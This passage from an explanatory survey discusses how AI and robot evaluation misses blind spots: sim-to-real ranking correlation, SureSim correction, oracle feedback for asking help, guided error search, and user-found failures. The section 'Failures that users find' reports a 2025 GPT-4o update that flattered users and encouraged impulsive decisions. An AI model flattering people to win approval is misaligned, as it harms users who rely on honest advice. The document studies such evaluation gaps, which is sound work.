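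Part of this disagreement is probably chance. A policy called InternVLA-A1 came second in the real-world trials but tied for second-last among the nine in simulation. Its real-world success rate was 4.7%, compared with 2.4% for the two policies behind third place. Those rates are about 8 and 4 successes in 170 runs, so a few lucky grasps could have changed the order.

### How a good average hides a blind spot

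*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ranked five policies on a real robot and in three simulators, separately for changes in the scene's appearance, the layout of objects, the wording of instructions, and the objects to be handled. In one simulator, VLA-Arena, the correlation between simulated and real rankings averaged 0.575, but it was 1.0 for changes in wording and 0 for changes in appearance. The average could therefore mislead a developer choosing a policy for a robot in a badly lit warehouse, because lighting affects appearance, the one category where the simulator was no help. With only five policies, though, each of these correlations is very uncertain.

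Another simulator, SIMPLER, had no test with unfamiliar objects, although these caused the largest drop in performance on the real robot. Its average of 0.400 covers only the other three changes, so the omission didn't lower its score.

A correlation can even be perfect while every policy has the same serious blind spot. Suppose a driving simulator is accurate except that it has no ambulances, and five cars complete 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90% of their simulated drives. On real roads, 2% of drives involve an ambulance, and every car fails all of those. Each car's real score is then 98% of its simulated score:

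| Car | Simulated success | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 68.6% |
| B | 75% | 73.5% |
| C | 80% | 78.4% |
| D | 85% | 83.3% |
| E | 90% | 88.2% |

The correlation is exactly 1, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change it, and the ranking is also correct. The simulator would be excellent for choosing the best car, but it wouldn't help the developers discover that all five block ambulances. To find that out, they would have to read the records of individual failed drives, and an ambulance would have to appear in at least one of them.

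### Combining real and simulated trials

Real trials are slow, so developers want to get as much as possible from each one. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe a method called SureSim that uses a few real trials to correct the average from many simulated ones. In its simpler version, the estimate of real performance is

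$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right),$$

where the first term is the average score in $N$ simulated trials and the second is the average difference between real scores $Y_i$ and simulated scores $f_i$ in $n$ paired trials.

Suppose a robot averages 80% in 700 simulated trials. In 60 paired trials, it averages 78% in simulation and 66% in reality. The simulator therefore overestimates performance by 12 points, and subtracting those from 80% gives an estimated real-world average of 68%. This subtraction corrects for the simulator's average error, even when that error is large.

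The method saves real trials only if the simulator predicts which individual trials will go well. When $N$ is very large, the remaining uncertainty comes from the paired differences, so there is a gain only if these vary less than the real scores do. If $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and $\rho$ is their correlation, the condition is

$$\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_f^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f < \sigma_Y^2, \quad\text{or}\quad \rho > \frac{\sigma_f}{2\sigma_Y}.$$

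If the real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation between paired trials therefore has to exceed 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested this on robot arms that picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. For one policy, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed for an equally precise result by more than 25%. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%. When they left out a starting position that had been hard both in simulation and in reality, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method gave no benefit. The simulator apparently reproduced the difference between hard and easy positions but not the small differences among the easy ones.

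SureSim's statistical guarantee is valuable, but it covers only the average over the kinds of situation from which the team drew its real trials. With 60 paired trials, the 90% range for the first policy was still 16 percentage points wide. A situation that makes up 1% of real use and always causes failure would lower the average by one point, too little to detect in a range that wide. The team also removed simulated objects, such as plates, that had no counterpart in the real collection. This kept the comparison fair but limited the result to the kinds of object the team had collected.

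### Learning when to ask for help

A system can't use an average to predict when it is about to make a mistake. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried to predict blind spots state by state, using feedback from an oracle that had information the system lacked. They tested this in two simple games, with an altered version of each standing in for the real world.

In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The altered version sometimes drops a bad fruit in the right half of the screen, and the agent loses 100 points if it is directly under one. The agent can see where a fruit is but not whether it is bad. In FlappyBird, the agent flies a bird between pipes and earns points for flying high. Some pipes in the altered version are copper, and the agent loses 100 points for flying high near those. It can't see what a pipe is made of.

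The oracle was a program trained on the altered game. In its strict form it accepted only the best action, and in its lenient form it accepted anything that wasn't a serious mistake. It gave feedback in several ways:

- **Random states.** The oracle considers situations drawn at random. It either judges the agent's action or only shows what it would do itself.
- **Demonstrations.** The oracle plays the game while the agent notes where it would have acted differently. In one version the oracle then judges those differences, and in the other the agent treats each difference as a possible mistake.
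- **Corrections.** The agent plays and the oracle interrupts when it sees an unacceptable action.

The resulting labels are unreliable. Approval when the fruit is good doesn't mean the same position is safe when the fruit is bad. And if the agent stayed still where the oracle would have moved left, both actions may have been fine.

To combine conflicting labels, the researchers used the Dawid–Skene algorithm from 1979. It starts with a guess about which states are blind spots, uses the guess to estimate how often blind spots and safe states receive each label, revises the guess, and repeats. Suppose it estimates that 10% of states are blind spots, and that "unacceptable" labels make up 40% of the labels on blind spots and 5% of those on safe states. For a state with two such labels out of five, the probability of a blind spot is

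$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6^3}{0.1 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6^3 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95^3} \approx 0.64.$$

A majority vote would have called this state safe. When the oracle judges actions directly, the algorithm can also use the fact that a safe state never gets an "unacceptable" label.

A classifier then learned to predict blind spots from the features that the agent could see, including in states that the feedback had not covered. This table gives its F1 scores on Catcher. An F1 score combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of blind spots found, and 1 is perfect:

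| Feedback | Strict, covered states | Strict, new states | Lenient, covered states | Lenient, new states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states, judged | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| Random states, compared | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, judged | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, compared | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

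Random states gave the best results, but nobody can put a real car into random situations and ask an expert about each one. Among the practical methods, corrections did much better than demonstrations when the oracle was lenient. An expert player moves away from a bad fruit early, so a demonstration rarely includes the positions close to the fruit where the agent would get into trouble. In a correction run, the agent heads towards the fruit, and a lenient oracle steps in only when the danger is serious. A strict oracle interrupts as soon as the agent departs from what the oracle would do, so the agent sees much the same states as in a demonstration, and the scores are similar.

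### When a warning model makes things worse

The researchers then let the agent ask the oracle what to do whenever the classifier predicted a blind spot. The results on FlappyBird were:

| Agent | Reward, strict | Asked for help | Reward, lenient | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 13 | 100% | 13 | 100% |
| Never asks | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| Demonstrations, judged | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |
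| Demonstrations, compared | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |

With a lenient oracle, the agent trained on judged demonstrations scored 57 points lower than one that never asked for help. The expert had flown low from the start of each approach to a copper pipe, but it judged the agent's preference for flying higher at that point acceptable because no harm had been done yet. The classifier learned that those states were safe, so the agent didn't ask for help there. It flew high and reached dangerous positions that no demonstration had covered. This explains why the demonstrations didn't help, but not why the agent did worse than with no help at all.

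The cruder method, which treated every difference from the expert as a possible mistake, worked better here because it made the agent cautious.

In their longer 2020 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that corrections leave the most dangerous states unlabeled, because the oracle steers the agent away before it reaches them. An agent that starts a game in one of those states therefore has no warning. The researchers reduced the problem by estimating how the game responds to each action and extending each warning to the states that would probably have followed.

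Predicting blind spots more accurately didn't always make the agent safer. In one set of Catcher tests, a different expert replaced the original and chose acceptable but not always optimal actions. The F1 score on new states rose from 0.26 to 0.40, but the agent's reward fell from 45 to −10. The system had underestimated how common blind spots were, so the agent asked for help 15% of the time instead of 29%. These tests used 50,000 labels from the oracle, which is a lot for such a simple game.

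The approach also assumes that blind spots are linked to features the agent can see. An agent that can't recognise ambulances might still learn to ask for help near large white vehicles, though asking near every white van would soon exhaust the person helping. In Catcher, position is a useful clue because bad fruit falls only on the right. If one fruit in a hundred were bad and could fall anywhere, the classifier could only flag every fruit or none.

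### Searching for confident mistakes

Other methods look for errors in data that a system has already processed. In 2017 Lakkaraju and colleagues published a guided search for errors that classifiers make with high confidence. According to Ramakrishnan and colleagues, a program groups similar examples and then uses a bandit algorithm to choose which group a person should check next. Bandit algorithms mostly choose the option that has given the best results so far, but occasionally try the others.

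Suppose a classifier has confidently marked 10,000 customer messages as not urgent, and about 2% of them are actually urgent. A person who checks 200 at random will find about four mistakes. Now suppose a program first sorts the messages into ten equal groups, and 18% of one group are mistakes but only 0.2% of each of the others. If the person checks ten messages from each group, they have an 86% chance of finding at least one mistake in the bad group, and using the remaining 100 checks there should find about 18 more. These might all be polite messages from elderly customers about gas leaks, a category nobody had thought of.

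If the urgent messages have nothing in common that the program can measure, it will scatter them across all ten groups, and guided search will do no better than chance. The search also can't find an unusual kind of emergency that isn't among the 10,000 real messages. Ramakrishnan and colleagues add that the method is hard to extend to agents, because an agent's own actions determine which states it visits and several actions may be acceptable in each.

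Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost relied on people's imagination instead. In their system, Beat the Machine, they paid people to submit examples that a classifier would get wrong, and paid more when the classifier was more confident in its mistake. If the top payment were a dollar, someone who found a hateful web page that the classifier labeled harmless with 95% confidence might earn 95 cents, while a borderline case might earn 55. People found far more high-confidence errors this way than standard sampling did, and the errors tended to cluster in coherent areas that the model had missed rather than being isolated oddities.

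One advantage over the red-team generators discussed earlier is that the people submitting examples don't have to start from the designer's list of attack types. But somebody still has to define what counts as a mistake. If the classifier is being tested on whether it recognizes hateful pages, nobody will earn anything for showing that it also blocks pages about breast cancer, unless the rules count that as an error.

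### Failures that users find

People use language models in far more situations than any test can include. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it excessively flattering. The model praised bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users noticed almost at once, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

In May 2025, OpenAI published an account of what its testing had missed. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured flattery, and OpenAI released it. The company also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A test set that represented users well in 2024 could therefore have become unrepresentative without anyone changing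 it.

The trial with users took place outside the designers' environment but still missed the problem, because OpenAI measured success by users' approval. People often like flattering answers when they get them, so their approval was a poor sign of whether the answers were good for them. Wider use exposed the failure because people compared examples and complained in public.

Between August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models intermittently made their answers worse. Some replies to English questions included stray Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The bugs were not in the models' training, but they exposed a gap in the company's tests. Privacy rules that limited engineers' access to conversations also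 slowed the investigation.

Both problems were found because users could see that something was wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with an unfamiliar tax form may not be able to tell that the answer is wrong, and may never connect it with a fine a year later. Complaints are therefore a reasonable way to find visible failures, but they don't give a good estimate of how many others there are.

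### Harm during discovery, and mistaken oracles

A real trial can cause the dangerous failure it is meant to detect. To learn that a car blocks ambulances, the developers may have to let it block one. They can reduce the risk by having a person drive while the software only records what it would have done, but this collects the same kind of data as a demonstration. If the driver pulls over early, the car never reaches the position where the software would have been stuck in front of the ambulance, so the record may show only a small difference in timing. Letting the software drive under supervision gives more informative data, as corrections did in Catcher, but someone has to watch constantly and react in time.

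Someone or something also has to judge whether a trial succeeded. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that control robots and laboratory equipment, cites a test of 13 automated detectors that judged whether a robot had succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. The survey also cites an analysis in which about a quarter of a system's failed attempts involved a success condition that the instructions had left out or contradicted. In those cases, the judging may be at fault rather than the robot.

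Human oracles have blind spots as well. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) therefore models the errors of both the person and the agent and passes control between them. The method also compares a person's demonstrations with the agent's experience to identify features that the person uses and the agent lacks. If drivers keep pulling over for no reason that appears in the car's data, the data are probably missing something, even if nobody has identified it yet. The method can't find a feature that the person also misses. A driver who can't hear a siren over loud music, for example, will demonstrate the same mistake as the car.
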